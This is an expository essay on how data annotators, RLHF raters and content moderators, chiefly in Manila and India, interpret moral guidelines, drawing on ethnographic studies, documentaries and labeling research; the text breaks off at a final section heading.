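# How data annotators, raters and content moderators interpret moral guidelines: what fieldwork shows

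## What annotators, raters and moderators do, and how their judgments reach an AI system

Data annotation is paid work in which people label text, images, audio or video so that a computer program can learn from the examples. An annotator might draw a box around each pedestrian in a street photograph, or mark a sentence as hate speech. Companies that build AI systems or run social media platforms buy this work in large quantities, mostly from outsourcing firms. Much of it requires workers to judge whether something is cruel, indecent or dangerous, and the companies supply written rules for these judgments. Researchers have studied how workers interpret the rules, and how much their own sense of right and wrong affects their answers, mostly by going to the workplaces and asking them.

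Smart, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Discipline and Label*, list annotator, labeler and rater among a set of largely interchangeable job titles, but it helps to distinguish some of them. An annotator, or labeler, attaches labels to data. A rater is an annotator who scores or ranks the answers of a language model, the kind of system behind a chat assistant. A content moderator decides whether a post stays on a platform. The moderator's decision immediately affects the person who posted it, whereas an annotator's label has no effect until a model has learned from it. The roles still overlap, because moderators' decisions accumulate into datasets that platforms use to train automatic detection systems, as Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*.

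Much annotation requires moral judgment because it sorts people and their conduct, not just objects such as bicycles. To mark a sentence as hate speech, a worker has to decide which groups a remark can wrong, and how badly. A rater who picks the less harmful of two answers needs some view of harm. Moderators have to make such judgments too. In the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Who Cleans Up the Internet?*, the researcher Sarah T. Roberts, who began interviewing moderators in 2012, describes people who check posts against platform policy and local law in seconds. She says they also draw on their own taste, as far as it matches the firm's standard. That condition is odd, because workers can tell whether their taste matches the standard only where the standard is clear, and in those cases they hardly need their taste.

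### One insult, from guideline to model

In an invented example, someone posts under a news story about a failed burglary: "Typical coast people, too lazy even to steal properly." The client, the company that orders the labels, wants every post marked as hateful, offensive or normal.

The client's staff begin by writing a guideline. If they define hate speech as an attack on people for their race, religion or nationality, and leave out region of birth, they have made a moral choice before any worker sees a post. How far that choice binds the workers depends on how much detail they get. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) split 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and gave every group the same 200 Twitter posts. One group answered whether they personally felt a post was hateful, another worked from detailed rules,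 and the third had only a short definition of hate speech. The researchers measured inter-annotator agreement, which is how often workers give the same item the same label, using Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance. Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Annotators reached a kappa of 0.78 with detailed rules, 0.20 when going by personal feeling and 0.15 with the short definition. Those going by personal feeling agreed 74 percent of the time, but the kappa formula implies that chance alone would have produced about 67 percent agreement. So a detailed guideline can greatly reduce the role of personal judgment in labeling, while a brief one hardly reduces it. High agreement shows only that people applied the same rule, which may be a bad one. Röttger and colleagues add that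 every guideline has gaps where annotators must use their own judgment. The coast insult falls into one of these gaps.

Three workers now label it. The first grew up on the coast, has heard the line all her life, and marks it hateful. The second marks it offensive. The third thinks it a feeble joke and marks it normal. Such disagreement is common in real data. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, examined HateXplain, a public dataset in which three crowdworkers gave each of 20,148 posts one of these labels. The workers disagreed on nearly half of the posts in the training portion. In the test portion, 43 percent of the disputes were only between "hateful" and "offensive". Three labels allow four patterns of dispute, so this is more than an even share of 25 percent, but still less than half.

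The words that workers highlighted to justify their labels are better evidence. Among pairs who split between hateful and offensive, 58 percent shared at least half of their highlighted words, and some had highlighted exactly the same words. They had seen the same thing in the post but placed the boundary between the two labels differently. Muhumuza and colleagues concede that with three labels per post they cannot tell a cultural difference from a personal quirk, or rule out that one worker in a split misread the post.

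Quality assurance comes next. At the Argentine firm where Miceli, Schuessler and Yang did fieldwork for *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), "creators" label the data and "reviewers" confirm or correct the labels. Some projects add more checks. For *StarFlow* (2025), a project on turning sketches into software workflows, a vendor put each label from its 24 annotators in India through at least three stages of review. These corrections can change the overall result. If the reviewer of the coast insult changes the third worker's "normal" to "offensive", the change creates a majority where the workers had given three different answers.

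A gold label is an answer that the client or vendor fixes in advance to score a worker's accuracy, so it affects the workers more than the post. For *NormViz* (2026), a benchmark about cultural norms, researchers recruited annotators from the country in question and tested them on five pairs of images whose answers the researchers considered unambiguous. Only those who got four pairs right could continue. The test presumably keeps out careless people, but it would also keep out someone who sees her country's norms differently from the researchers, and the score would look the same in both cases.

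Suppose another regional insult in the day's batch carries the gold label "offensive". The worker from the coast marks it hateful, gets a lower accuracy score, and so has a reason, sometimes a strong one, to answer differently next time. In *The poverty of ethical AI*, Muldoon, Cant and colleagues (2023) quote a worker at Sama, an outsourcing firm in Kenya and Uganda, on how the company decides whose contract to renew: "It is purely based on the scores."

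The vote on the original post then comes out two to one, so the dataset records only "offensive" and drops the view of the one worker the insult was about. According to the survey *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), majority voting assumes that a true answer is obtainable and desirable, and that consensus among annotators reflects it. In *Whose Ground Truth?*, Denton, Díaz and colleagues (2021) warn that majority voting can exclude the perspectives of minority annotators.

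Last, the resulting labels are used to train a classifier, a program that sorts new posts into the categories. Muhumuza and colleagues trained one on HateXplain's majority labels. It matched the majority on 80 percent of the posts on which all the workers had agreed and 58 percent of the disputed ones, a gap hidden by the overall figure of 69 percent. When it mislabeled a post that workers had split on between hateful and offensive, it gave its answer an average probability of 0.71. Training on the proportions of the vote instead of the majority label made no significant difference to accuracy. A version that modeled the workers separately gave its mistakes a lower average probability (0.50) but was slightly less accurate on disputed posts. I would not read the 58 percent as plain failure, because being "right" about a disputed post usually means agreeing with two workers out of three. The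 high probability the classifier gives its mistakes is the greater worry, because its users cannot see that the workers were split.

### How raters shape a chat assistant

Chat assistants learn from raters by a longer route. A language model first learns to predict the next words in an enormous body of text, which teaches it to write fluently and also to reproduce whatever abuse the text contained. Developers then correct it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model toward answers that raters prefer. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, breaks the method into four steps:

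1. Raters rank several answers by some criterion, such as harmfulness.
2. Where more than one rater has judged the same answers, developers combine the rankings, for instance by majority.
3. The developers use the rankings to train a reward model, a second program that predicts how raters would score any answer, including answers that no rater has seen.
4. They adjust the language model until it produces more of the answers that the reward model scores highly.

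Some newer methods skip the reward model and train on the preferences directly.

Suppose a user asks for a joke about coast people. One answer gives the line about burglars, the other declines, and a rater prefers the second. The preference label records that choice but not the reason for it. The rater may have found the joke cruel or unfunny, or may have remembered a page of the guideline about stereotypes. Whatever the reason, the reward model generalizes from the choice to requests about other groups. Developers now also train models on tasks whose answers a computer can check, but Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) note in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that human preferences remain central to safety training, where the moral judgments are made.

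### Client, vendor, worker

The people who write a guideline and the people who apply it seldom work for the same company. *Where does AI come from?* (Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues, 2025) describes AI developers as combining outsourcing, which moves work to another firm, with offshoring, which moves it to another country. The developers still set the standards, but a vendor stands between them and the workers. Some vendors run online marketplaces, such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, where software hands out small tasks to people at home. Others are business process outsourcing firms, best known for running call centers, with offices, shifts and human managers. A marketplace worker reads the guideline more or less alone, while an office worker also learns it from a trainer, a team leader and a reviewer, each of whom has their own interpretation.

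Smart and colleagues observe that annotators seldom have a way to question the labels they must apply. Many also do not know what they are helping to build. Du and Okolo (2025), in *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South*, cite an investigation which found that Kenyan labelers on the platform Remotasks did not know it belonged to Scale AI, a supplier of data to large technology companies.

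Muldoon and colleagues write that American and European companies first sent such office work to cheaper regions of their own countries. By the early 2000s, better communications let them send it to India and the Philippines. Nairobi later offered a highly educated, English-speaking population with very high youth unemployment. It also became a center of impact sourcing, which is outsourcing that recruits workers from poor or displaced groups as a social mission. Sama, founded in 2008, pioneered the practice. Language and old colonial ties also influence where companies send the work, and Tubaro and colleagues found French companies looking to Madagascar for workers.

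Every account mentions low wages, but wages alone do not explain where the work is done. DevelopmentAid's *Africa's BPO boom* describes African labor as cheaper than labor in India or the Philippines, where pay has risen. Yet the Rockefeller Foundation's *The Case for Impact Sourcing* put the full yearly cost of an outsourced worker in 2014, including offices and telecommunications, at $12,500 or more in Kenya and $11,000 or less in India. Kenyans were nevertheless still doing AI training and moderation in March 2026, as Koebler reported in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*. Where the work is done also matters for moral judgment. Pidoux and colleagues argue that moderators in such places work under guidelines designed for English-speaking Western settings, and that these guidelines take little account of the moderators' own social and political circumstances.

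### What fieldwork can see of a decision made in seconds

An ethnographer spends a long time in a workplace, watching, listening and reading its documents. *Making Data Work Count* (2023) is an ethnographic study of annotation centers where senior analysts check labels made by recent graduates. An ethnographer can observe a team leader explaining a rule or a reviewer overruling someone, but not what a worker thinks while deciding how to judge a post.

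In participant observation, the researcher does the job herself and learns firsthand how little time there is, which cases the guideline doesn't cover, and how it feels to get a bad score. But her reactions to a post may differ from her colleagues', since she probably has a different upbringing and needs the wage less.

Interviews can include people who have left the job, and they can reveal beliefs about sin or duty that computer logs don't record. Their weakness is that people give their reasons after they have made the judgment. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose the better of two AI answers and then explain the choice. On four trials per person, the explanation page secretly showed the answer they had rejected. Participants didn't report the swap in 91 percent of these 200 trials. One participant praised a rejected answer about why people call Lucifer the morning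 star as specific and accurate, though it contained factual errors. Wu links the result to older psychology, including Jonathan Haidt's theory that people make moral judgments quickly and then reason mostly to justify them.

Interviews are still useful, but for a narrower purpose. Wu's participants were judging unfamiliar text with little at stake, and in earlier experiments on moral and political attitudes people noticed between a third and a half of the swaps. A moderator who has applied one rule to thousands of posts and argued about it with colleagues probably knows her reasons better than the people in these experiments did. Even so, her interview answers are better evidence of the principles she holds than of what led to her decision on a particular post.

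Limited access also restricts what researchers can learn. Muldoon and colleagues conducted 46 interviews at Sama, most of which the company arranged in its own meeting rooms, so they checked the answers against those of a separate group of current and former workers. Nondisclosure agreements keep other people from talking. To show that a worker's belief changed a label, a researcher would also need to see the label, preferably alongside that of a colleague who does not share the belief, but the labels belong to the client.

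### Rival answers to "whose values?"

The coast insult entered the dataset as "offensive", and there are at least five accounts of whose values that word carries.

A label may carry the worker's own values, which come from her local moral sense, the ideas of right and wrong she brings from faith, family, community and country. If so, labels should vary with the worker's background, most of all where the guideline gives little detail. The low agreement under Röttger and colleagues' short definition fits this account. The high agreement under their detailed rules fits a different one, in which the worker applies the guideline writer's values whether or not she shares them. Some clients want workers to do this. Denton and colleagues give the example of a dataset meant to capture a platform's policy, for which the developer may ask annotators to set their lived experience aside.

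A third possibility is that a label records the worker's guess about the requester's or audience's values, which could be wrong. Denton and colleagues, drawing on fieldwork by Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, report that workers tend to judge ambiguous cases from the requester's standpoint, often knowing little about the requester's goals. Roberts likewise describes companies training moderators to adopt the tastes of an imagined audience.

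The scoring system can also determine the label. A worker may think an insult is hateful and believe the client would agree, but still mark it "offensive" because reviewers have corrected her before. An observer could tell this apart from faithful rule-following only from her own account or from a change in her labels after a correction.

On the last account, a label may not reflect any settled value. Ghafouri and colleagues found a rater who scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a stock greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. They borrow the term "non-attitude" from survey research for an answer that a person gives without holding an opinion, and they distinguish it from a preference that the person constructs on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. Harm ratings also varied, with one rater giving 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear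 reactor's controls and 0 to a near-equivalent request that used different technical terms. Most ratings were steadier. When the same person rated two equivalent requests, the scores fell within 15 points of each other 71 percent of the time and more than 30 points apart 17 percent of the time. Instability on that scale can explain some labels, but hardly all of them.

These accounts can all be true at once, even of one worker in one shift. They are hard to tell apart whenever they predict the same label. If an annotator finds a post hateful, the rule classes it as hateful, and she believes the client would agree, her label is not evidence for any one account over the others. The evidence has to come from cases where the worker's conscience conflicts with the rule, the client or the score.

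## Manila: moderators who saw their work as removing sin

One such conflict arose at a large Silicon Valley social media company that Roberts (2016) calls MegaTech in *Commercial Content Moderation*. The company's internal policy did not treat blackface, the racist caricature of Black people by performers in dark makeup, as hate speech by default. Max Breen (also a pseudonym), a white moderator aged 24, thought the policy was wrong. Moderators could send a video to a policy team of four or five people and ask why it was allowed, and the two groups met every week. Breen argued with the team about blackface repeatedly and estimated that he had "probably ten meltdowns" over it. The team always heard him out but never changed the rule, so he had to leave the videos up.

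Breen held a firm view, stated it at the time, and followed the policy anyway, which makes this one of the clearest cases in fieldwork of a rule writer's values overriding a worker's. Roberts concludes that company or platform demands take precedence over moderators' own moral codes. A longtime moderator who had become a manager told her the job means putting aside one's beliefs and morality. Roberts attributes MegaTech's rule to profit, reasoning that a platform most users found too restrictive would lose the audience it sells to advertisers. That is plausible, though Breen's account doesn't include the policy team's own reasons.

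Roberts also gives a possible counterexample. Hillary Adams posted a YouTube video of her father, a Texas family court judge, beating her when she was a teenager. The video seemed to break YouTube's rules on shocking content and violence against children, yet it stayed up and drew two million views in two days. Roberts infers that a moderator must have sided with Adams, but managers may equally have made an exception for a video that exposed abuse.

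### Judging for an audience on the other side of the world

Roberts went on to study moderators who, unlike Breen, could not argue in person with the people who set their rules. She had completed her dissertation on the industry, *Behind the Screen* (2014), at the University of Illinois. By 2018, her research had taken her to the office towers of Metro Manila, she recalls in *Meet the people who scar themselves to clean up our social media*. Restaurants below the towers start happy hour at seven in the morning, when the night shift ends.

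Roberts's 2019 book, which shares the dissertation's main title, draws on interviews in both places. According to *The Internet's Invisible Cleanup Crew*, Jacobin's review of the book, she met a group of moderators in a coffee shop at a Quezon City mall, near a monument to outsourcing workers. The Filipinos she interviewed had taken moderation jobs when better call center positions weren't available. She also talked to executives of American contracting firms and to young graduates in San Francisco who had hoped for careers in technology but got temporary contracts.

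Roberts writes that moderators learn to adopt the tastes of an imagined audience, which is often foreign and may hold values that conflict with their own. Her second essay, *Digital Refuse* (2016), says a moderator has to know the tastes of the site's presumed users, the culture of the place the platform comes from, the relevant law and the platform's own rules, often while working in a second language. Some of this knowledge is unpleasant to acquire. To recognize a slur, for example, a moderator in Manila has to learn how another country insults its minorities. However, the moderators Roberts quotes at length on policy worked at MegaTech, so her account describes what the job demands and is not testimony from Manila.

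*Rated SPG*, a student thesis by Nangan, Antaran and colleagues (2024), draws on interviews with five women who moderated TikTok videos in Iloilo, a city well south of Manila. One of them, whom the thesis calls Kat, reviewed videos from the United States and had trouble with slang. She would pass a video as harmless, and a quality analyst would mark her decision as a mistake because a phrase had a second meaning. Another moderator, Mikaela, had more trouble with the client's analysts. Those in Los Angeles had been replaced by Indian analysts, and her team had to adjust because, she said, the new analysts thought and interpreted policy differently.

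So Mikaela had to satisfy analysts in a third country, although American users might see the videos. Before each shift, her team spent an hour with its own analyst going over new policies and the client's answers to the moderators' questions. In those meetings, moderators could ask what a rule meant. Breen's meetings had also let him say that a rule was wrong, although doing so didn't help him.

### *The Cleaners*

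Many people first heard of Manila's moderators through *The Cleaners* (2018), a documentary by the German directors Hans Block and Moritz Riesewieck. The film shows a handful of unnamed moderators. Cabana points out in *Film Review* that the empty offices where they sit are sets, not their real workplaces. The directors needed months to find people willing to talk, because the workers had signed nondisclosure agreements.

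One moderator in the film says the job is to look for sin and eliminate it. Another had a deeply religious upbringing and is increasingly drawn to the sexual material she screens, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chilling documentary ‘The Cleaners’ explores the costs of a corporately sanitized Internet*. A third supports Rodrigo Duterte, then president of the Philippines, whose campaign against drugs killed thousands of people. He compares himself to a sniper on the side of good against evil.

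These three moderators see their work differently. Calling a post a sin condemns it whether or not it violates the guidelines. The moderator who makes the sniper comparison draws on war and politics, and treats deletion as a small part of Duterte's cleansing of society. The job seems to be changing the woman with the religious upbringing, since the images are altering what she wants. Other people in the film tell no such story. Wan (2021), in *Laboring in Electronic and Digital Waste Infrastructures*, describes a man who stays in the job because his family depends on his pay and who hasn't told them what he does.

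In interviews, the directors gave a much fuller religious interpretation of the work. Block told Fortmann, in *In the Philippines Content Moderators Cleanse the Sins of the Digital World*, that most Filipinos grow up as devout Catholics and that suffering and sacrifice mean a great deal to them. He said a moderator who watches the sins of the world for eight or ten hours probably can't help feeling close to Jesus. Riesewieck also compared the moderators to Jesus, telling Buckmaster in *What I learned about social media moderation while making The Cleaners* that they take away the sins of the online world just as Jesus died for sinners. The directors spent a long time with these workers and may well have heard such things from them. But Cabana complains that the film doesn't follow up on the remark about sin, so it was mostly the directors who turned one moderator's word into a theology for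 the whole workforce.

They were also not the first to describe the work this way. In 2014 the journalist Adrian Chen, just back from reporting on moderators in the Philippines, published a conversation with Roberts under the headline *The Internet's Invisible Sin-Eaters*. In old British folk custom, a sin-eater took on a dead person's sins by eating a meal beside the body. Roberts later pointed Block and Riesewieck toward the Philippines, and she served as academic adviser to their film, as she disclosed in her 2018 article. Her research, Chen's reporting and the documentary are therefore not three independent sources.

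### A colonial past as a selling point

Block and Riesewieck found one reason so much of this work went to Manila in a vendor's promotional video. As Block described it to Fortmann, the video presented the Philippines as a country with values like those of the West because of 300 years of Spanish rule and another hundred under the American flag. (American rule lasted less than fifty years, from 1898 to 1946.) The pitch was that Filipinos know the sports and food Western customers like. Riesewieck added that vendors also claimed to know their customers' moral limits, which he called "simply not true". In the directors' view, Filipino Catholicism differs so much from religion in the West that having the same religion in name is no evidence that people make the same moral judgments.

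Riesewieck went further, telling Buckmaster that Facebook chose the Philippines because over 90 percent of its people are Christians, who supposedly know best what Western users want to see. The vendor's video shows how vendors sold the work, but it is weaker evidence of why Facebook bought it, and the company never replied to the filmmakers' requests for a statement. Outsourcing to the Philippines also has more ordinary explanations. Abuel's law journal article *Better in Moderation* (2024) cites the International Labour Organization's finding that low labor costs and an educated, skilled workforce were the main reasons for it. She lists English proficiency and "cultural affinity to North American markets" as further advantages, particularly because many of the firms offer customer support.

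In customer support, cultural affinity helps agents talk with customers. An agent who knows American sports, for example, can chat pleasantly with a caller from Ohio. Moderators don't talk to users, so a vendor that offers cultural affinity for moderation is making a much larger promise, that its workers will judge as Americans do.

Wan traces the pitch to colonial history. She borrows the phrase "Filipino/American relatability" from Padios, a scholar of Philippine call centers, to describe the affinity with the United States that American rule left behind. She also cites Breslow's argument that this relationship now serves to justify placing moderation in the Philippines. American contractors make a similar pitch at home. The executives Roberts met advertised their moderators as American, which Jacobin's reviewer calls xenophobia. In both cases the vendor offers the moderators' nationality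 in place of evidence of their good judgment.

Neither offer fits well with what Roberts found at MegaTech. If the client's rules override a moderator's morals, the client has little reason to pay for morals that match its own. Shared culture could still help where the guideline has a gap, or where a moderator has to tell a joke from a threat. Kat's trouble with American slang suggests that vendors may oversell even the shared culture, though she is only one worker.

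### Does faith help moderators bear the work?

Accounts of moderation in Manila often do not separate the claim that faith helps moderators endure what they see from the claim that it changes what they delete. Either could be true without the other. For example, a devout moderator might pray after every shift and still apply the client's policy exactly as written.

The first claim has some support. Riesewieck told Buckmaster that psychologists had advised the directors that moderators need a sense of mission, which makes the images less cruel to watch. In World Policy Journal's *Hans Block and Moritz Riesewieck on Moderating Social Media*, he also described moderators' pride in their work, and recalled that some said social media would be a complete mess without them. He added that many still suffered in silence.

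A separate 2019 Washington Post report describes Lester, a contractor in Manila who had moderated for YouTube and then Twitter. A year after quitting, he still prayed every week for the images to leave his mind. He turned to faith for relief, but the images still haunted him, so his case doesn't show that he found it. None of these accounts follows more and less devout moderators through the same work, which a researcher would have to do to learn whether faith protects them.

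Recent Filipino studies describe more everyday kinds of help. For *Sa Likod ng Screen*, Santos, Villegas and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten moderators in Cebu City with at least two years' experience, who coped through colleagues, wellness programs, humor, leisure and keeping work apart from home. The women in Iloilo told Nangan and colleagues about counselors, wellness breaks, lunchtime walks, coffee and days out. Mikaela took over torture videos from a colleague at the next desk who couldn't watch them. Four of the five women said the pay helped them keep going. Colleagues mattered most to the eleven moderators of child sexual abuse material whom Spence, Harrison and colleagues interviewed for *Content Moderators’ Strategies for Coping with the Stress of Moderating Content Online*.

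The absence of prayer from these lists is only weak evidence against the directors' account. Students who ask about coping at work will probably hear about breaks and colleagues, and where so many people pray, an interviewee may not think prayer worth mentioning. The samples also favor people who can cope, since everyone in the Cebu study had lasted at least two years and the Iloilo study excluded anyone with less than one year.

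*Understanding the Mental Well-Being of Filipino Content Moderators* (Andres, Item and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the directors' idea of a mission, reporting a theme of purpose and social contribution among nine moderators in Metro Manila. None of the nine had been in the job for more than six months, so the study can't show whether that sense of purpose lasts. A sense of purpose also needn't be religious. Moderators told Roberts they look at such material so that others don't have to, and she reports this without mentioning faith. Seeing the work as a sacrifice for others probably helps some moderators. Some Filipino moderators may understand that sacrifice in Catholic terms, but the few interviews available don't show that Catholicism makes this view of the work more helpful.

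### Care work for export, and the charge of exoticism

*Circuits of Care* (Marte-Wood and Dimatulac Santos, 2021) uses labor history to explain the same willingness to shield others. It describes moderation as the latest form of the United States' long dependence on Filipino care workers. Wan, drawing on a 2020 presentation of that work, compares moderators with the Filipinos who go abroad as domestic workers, nurses and teachers. Moderation also exports care, but the workers stay in the Philippines, which its supporters present as a benefit to the country.

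On this account, the client pays for workers' capacity to absorb distress on behalf of strangers. Faith may strengthen that capacity in some workers, but they take the job for the wages and because better jobs are scarce. *Ignored and Deleted* (Baek, 2022) describes subcontracted Filipino workers more impersonally, as a racialized filter through which Facebook's content passes.

Reading moderation as care work explains why Americans might expect Filipinos to do it, and why it gets so little of the recognition that moderators are now demanding. It is less useful for explaining individual decisions. Moderators in India, Germany and the United States don't share the same history of exported care, and the theory doesn't predict that a Filipino moderator would delete different posts than they would. Roberts also traces the outsourcing of moderation along old colonial routes, but she warns against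 treating all of it as exploitation. She writes that, at its best, an outsourcing job in the Philippines is a good professional job with relatively high pay.

Another objection to the religious story is that it makes Filipinos exotic. Block's interview with Fortmann lends support to this objection. Block mentions Bible verses on T-shirts and the few believers who have themselves nailed to crosses at Easter, then says that companies find in Manila a "weird mix of capitalism and religious fervor". Cabana, writing in a Filipino-Canadian newspaper, makes a slightly different complaint, that the documentary raises religion but explains too little about it. Cabana says the film "parachutes" into the work and has a blind spot about the country's religious culture.

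The directors' remarks about competence are harder to defend. Riesewieck told World Policy Journal that Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, should hire well-educated journalists to replace young Filipinos who know little about the subjects they moderate. Lack of local knowledge is a problem in moderation, but a journalist in California may know just as little about a war in Syria. The outsourcing industry also grew in the Philippines partly because its workers were well educated.

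Nobody explains Max Breen's meltdowns by his religion, either. His objection to blackface counts as a moral argument, while a Filipino moderator's talk of sin becomes evidence about a national character. Filipinos who share a religion also disagree on moral questions. When the Philippine House of Representatives passed a divorce bill in 2024, opponents cited Catholic doctrine, while many supporters considered the reform compatible with their faith. Still, one moderator did describe the job as eliminating sin, and omitting that to make the workforce look more secular would also be condescending. The charge of exoticism applies to using the remark to explain thousands of people, but not to reporting it.

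### Does faith change what they delete?

*The Cleaners* doesn't establish that moderators removed posts that the policy allows or left up posts that it forbids, as some would have if faith changed their decisions. The most likely example is a nude picture of Donald Trump by an American artist, which a moderator took down in 2016. The deletion alone doesn't show whether the moderator acted out of religious modesty or, as someone with no religion might have, applied a rule against nudity or misread an exception for art in a hurry.

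Some of the film's more serious examples have little to do with religious belief. A London group was archiving videos of the war in Syria when the videos began to disappear. According to the Los Angeles Times, they had been classed as terrorist propaganda during moderation. Riesewieck confirmed to Fortmann that the US Department of Homeland Security had helped write the global terrorism list that moderators work from. If so, the values behind those deletions came at least partly from the US government.

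Moderators could follow their own values in many decisions without anyone noticing, though they couldn't know in advance which decisions a reviewer would check. Wan, citing the film, reports that they review up to 25,000 images a day and that their employers allow them only three errors a month. At that pace, a moderator would make half a million decisions in twenty working days, and no one could get all but three right. The limit makes sense only because reviewers check just a small share of the work, which the Los Angeles Times reports.

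The scoring in Iloilo exposed strict moderators to that risk as well as lenient ones. Natalie, who moderated TikTok for about a year, told Nangan and colleagues that she had to watch disturbing videos in full to apply every relevant policy. The quality analyst recorded an error on her scorecard if she applied one policy too few or one too many. Another of the women, Candy, said that the whole team was expected to score 100 percent and might face a sanction if it failed. Moderators whose consciences were stricter than the guideline would tend to apply too many policies, so the scoring gave them a good reason not to remove sinful content that the client allowed.

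Abuel describes moderators as making decisions based on their own interpretation of the client's policies. Andres and colleagues found that empathy played a key role in the decisions of the nine moderators they interviewed, the most direct sign in the recent Filipino studies that feelings affect moderators' judgment. But empathy can mean pity for a person in a video, concern for a viewer who might see it, or sympathy with the user who posted it. The first two would often favor deletion, while the third might not. Nine interviews with people new to the job can't show that empathy caused any post to stay up or come down. Testing the effect of empathy or faith would require comparing different moderators' decisions on the same posts.

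Even that comparison might come too late for someone like Natalie, because after a year in the job, part of what she would call her own sense of right and wrong may have come from TikTok's policies. She told Nangan and colleagues that she had taken on a moderator's attitude and now reported graphic posts she saw on her own Facebook and Instagram accounts, in case they disturbed other people. She did this even though no client was scoring her there.

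## India: moderators deciding under speed and accuracy targets

Vendors in Manila presented their workers' culture as an asset, but clients have more often complained about the culture of Indian moderators. People in the American industry told Roberts that Indian moderators did poor work, and some called the cultural difference "such a disaster" that they had to cancel the outsourcing. If they were right, the moderators' local moral sense was affecting their decisions despite the guidelines, training and scoring. At MegaTech, however, Roberts found that company demands take precedence over moderators' own moral sense.

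### Is culture to blame?

In *Don't Blame Your Indian Content Moderator* (2019), Sabrina Ahmad examined allegations that Indian moderators are culturally biased. She spent a year at the Oxford Internet Institute studying how culture affects moderation, and interviewed Indian moderators, executives at the Indian firms that employ them, and policy specialists in the United States whose platforms send work to India. She concluded that the allegations are largely unsupported and that unclear policies may be the real problem.

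Ahmad discusses two well-known mistakes. In 2016, an American who had moderated for YouTube said the company's Indian team left up a video of schoolboys fighting because they thought the boys were adults. YouTube prohibited footage of minors fighting. In the other case, an interviewee in Roberts's research said Indian moderators had repeatedly removed pictures of people in bikinis, which the guidelines allowed.

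The case of the fighting boys reveals little about morality, because the moderators who took them for adults may have applied the rule correctly to what they thought they saw, whatever they felt about children fighting. The bikini removals are better evidence of a cultural difference, because the moderators kept making the same kind of mistake, always on the strict side. If the guideline had merely confused them, they should also have let through some pictures that it prohibited.

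Ahmad's own interviews included a similar case. Samantha (a pseudonym, like the other names in the study), who worked in moderation at a major video streaming platform, said it had removed its entire India team because the two countries' norms about sex were so different. She recalled the reaction to the Indian team's decisions as "But she's got her clothes on, what are you talking about?" Ahmad concedes that training was sometimes insufficient, especially for sexual content. Her evidence therefore supports a narrower conclusion than her title suggests. Culture may be a poor explanation for most bad decisions by Indian moderators, but it explains some decisions about sex fairly well.

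Her case that training usually works depends heavily on two interviewees. Aditya, an executive, described three strict weeks of training before moderators start on a live project, with lessons on the client country's culture, technology and accents. Kirit, a moderator, worked from 80 to 90 pages of guidelines and got a quality report every day. Kirit said some clients were happy and some weren't because some employees are better than others. Most people would explain uneven work in an American office the same way. But Aditya, as an executive, has a commercial reason to praise the firm's training, and neither interviewee could show how accurately moderators judged posts afterward.

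Ahmad is more persuasive about the double standard. Critics blame moderators' mistakes in general on complicated guidelines or poor training, but blame India when the moderators are Indian. She points out that Facebook's reviewers often disagree with one another about hate speech. Some American contractors have used the prejudice in their advertising, with the slogan "Outsource to Iowa. Not India."

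Ahmad also argues that Indian moderators are no more prone to bias than anyone else. This could be true even if they made more recorded errors. An American with firm views about swimwear will seldom break a rule written by other Americans, because her views mostly match the rule. An Indian moderator with equally firm but different views will break it more often, so more of her bias will be recorded as error. A fair comparison would have teams in both countries judge the same posts, first under an American guideline and then under an Indian one. Ahmad gives no error rates for either country.

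### Contracts, queues and penalties

Sana Ahmad studied how Indian firms organize content moderation. *Within and Without* (2019) reports three and a half months of fieldwork and 38 interviews of about an hour each. Her later chapter, *Who moderates my social media?* (2023), reports 35 interviews. Nine were with moderators and three with "content operators", who moderate or oversee moderation at Indian and regional social media firms. The rest were with vendors' managers, domestic social media companies, trade unions and civil society groups. No international platform took part. Her evidence is therefore stronger on how firms control the work than on what moderators think as they do it.

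The client and the vendor divide the work in a service level agreement, a contract that sets measurable standards such as how many posts the vendor must review and how fast. The client writes the moderation policies, manages the training and sets the standards for the software. The vendor handles wages, leave and conflicts at work. A moderator who objects to a rule can therefore complain to a manager who didn't write it and probably can't change it, whereas Max Breen was able to argue with the policy team.

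Moderators in Hyderabad had such objections. Privacy International's *Content moderators struggle with working conditions*, which summarizes a September 2023 Guardian report, describes managers telling moderators to leave up posts the moderators would rather remove, such as those showing animals being killed. As with Breen and blackface, what users saw depended on the rule rather than the moderators' own views.

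How much a moderator can decide depends on the contract. Sana Ahmad found that some moderators could delete a post and ban the user, while others could only tag a post with the policy it seemed to break. In some of these arrangements, a quality analyst or team leader made the final decision. A moderator with strict views about sex could still choose a harsher tag, but the analyst or team leader could overrule her before anything happened to the post.

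Vendors also give each moderator a monthly target, which depends on the type of content, the format and the size of the team. They warn a moderator who misses it, then move them to simpler work, and finally dismiss them, with a notice period of one to three months without the usual wages. Many of the moderators were "freshers" in their first job and hoped it would get them into the technology industry. The risk of losing that job gave them good reason not to spend five minutes on a difficult post.

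Her dissertation, *Ground Control* (2023), draws on more evidence: 66 interviews, three participant observations and 99 survey responses. It concludes that technology firms directly control the outsourced work, which is highly standardized and leaves moderators limited discretion. This fits poorly with the idea that Indian culture determines what stays online, but even limited discretion can matter when a moderator makes more than a thousand decisions a day.

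The moderators she met described their work in moral terms. Some said they were guarding the world against harmful content, a view their managers shared. One had reviewed live video and could report suicide attempts to an office in California, which would notify the authorities near the user. "It is my job to safeguard the societies through these social media platforms," the moderator told her. Like the sense of mission in Manila, this is a commitment to the job as a whole. It suits the vendor because a moderator can believe in protecting society without questioning any particular rule.

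### Nineteen seconds a post

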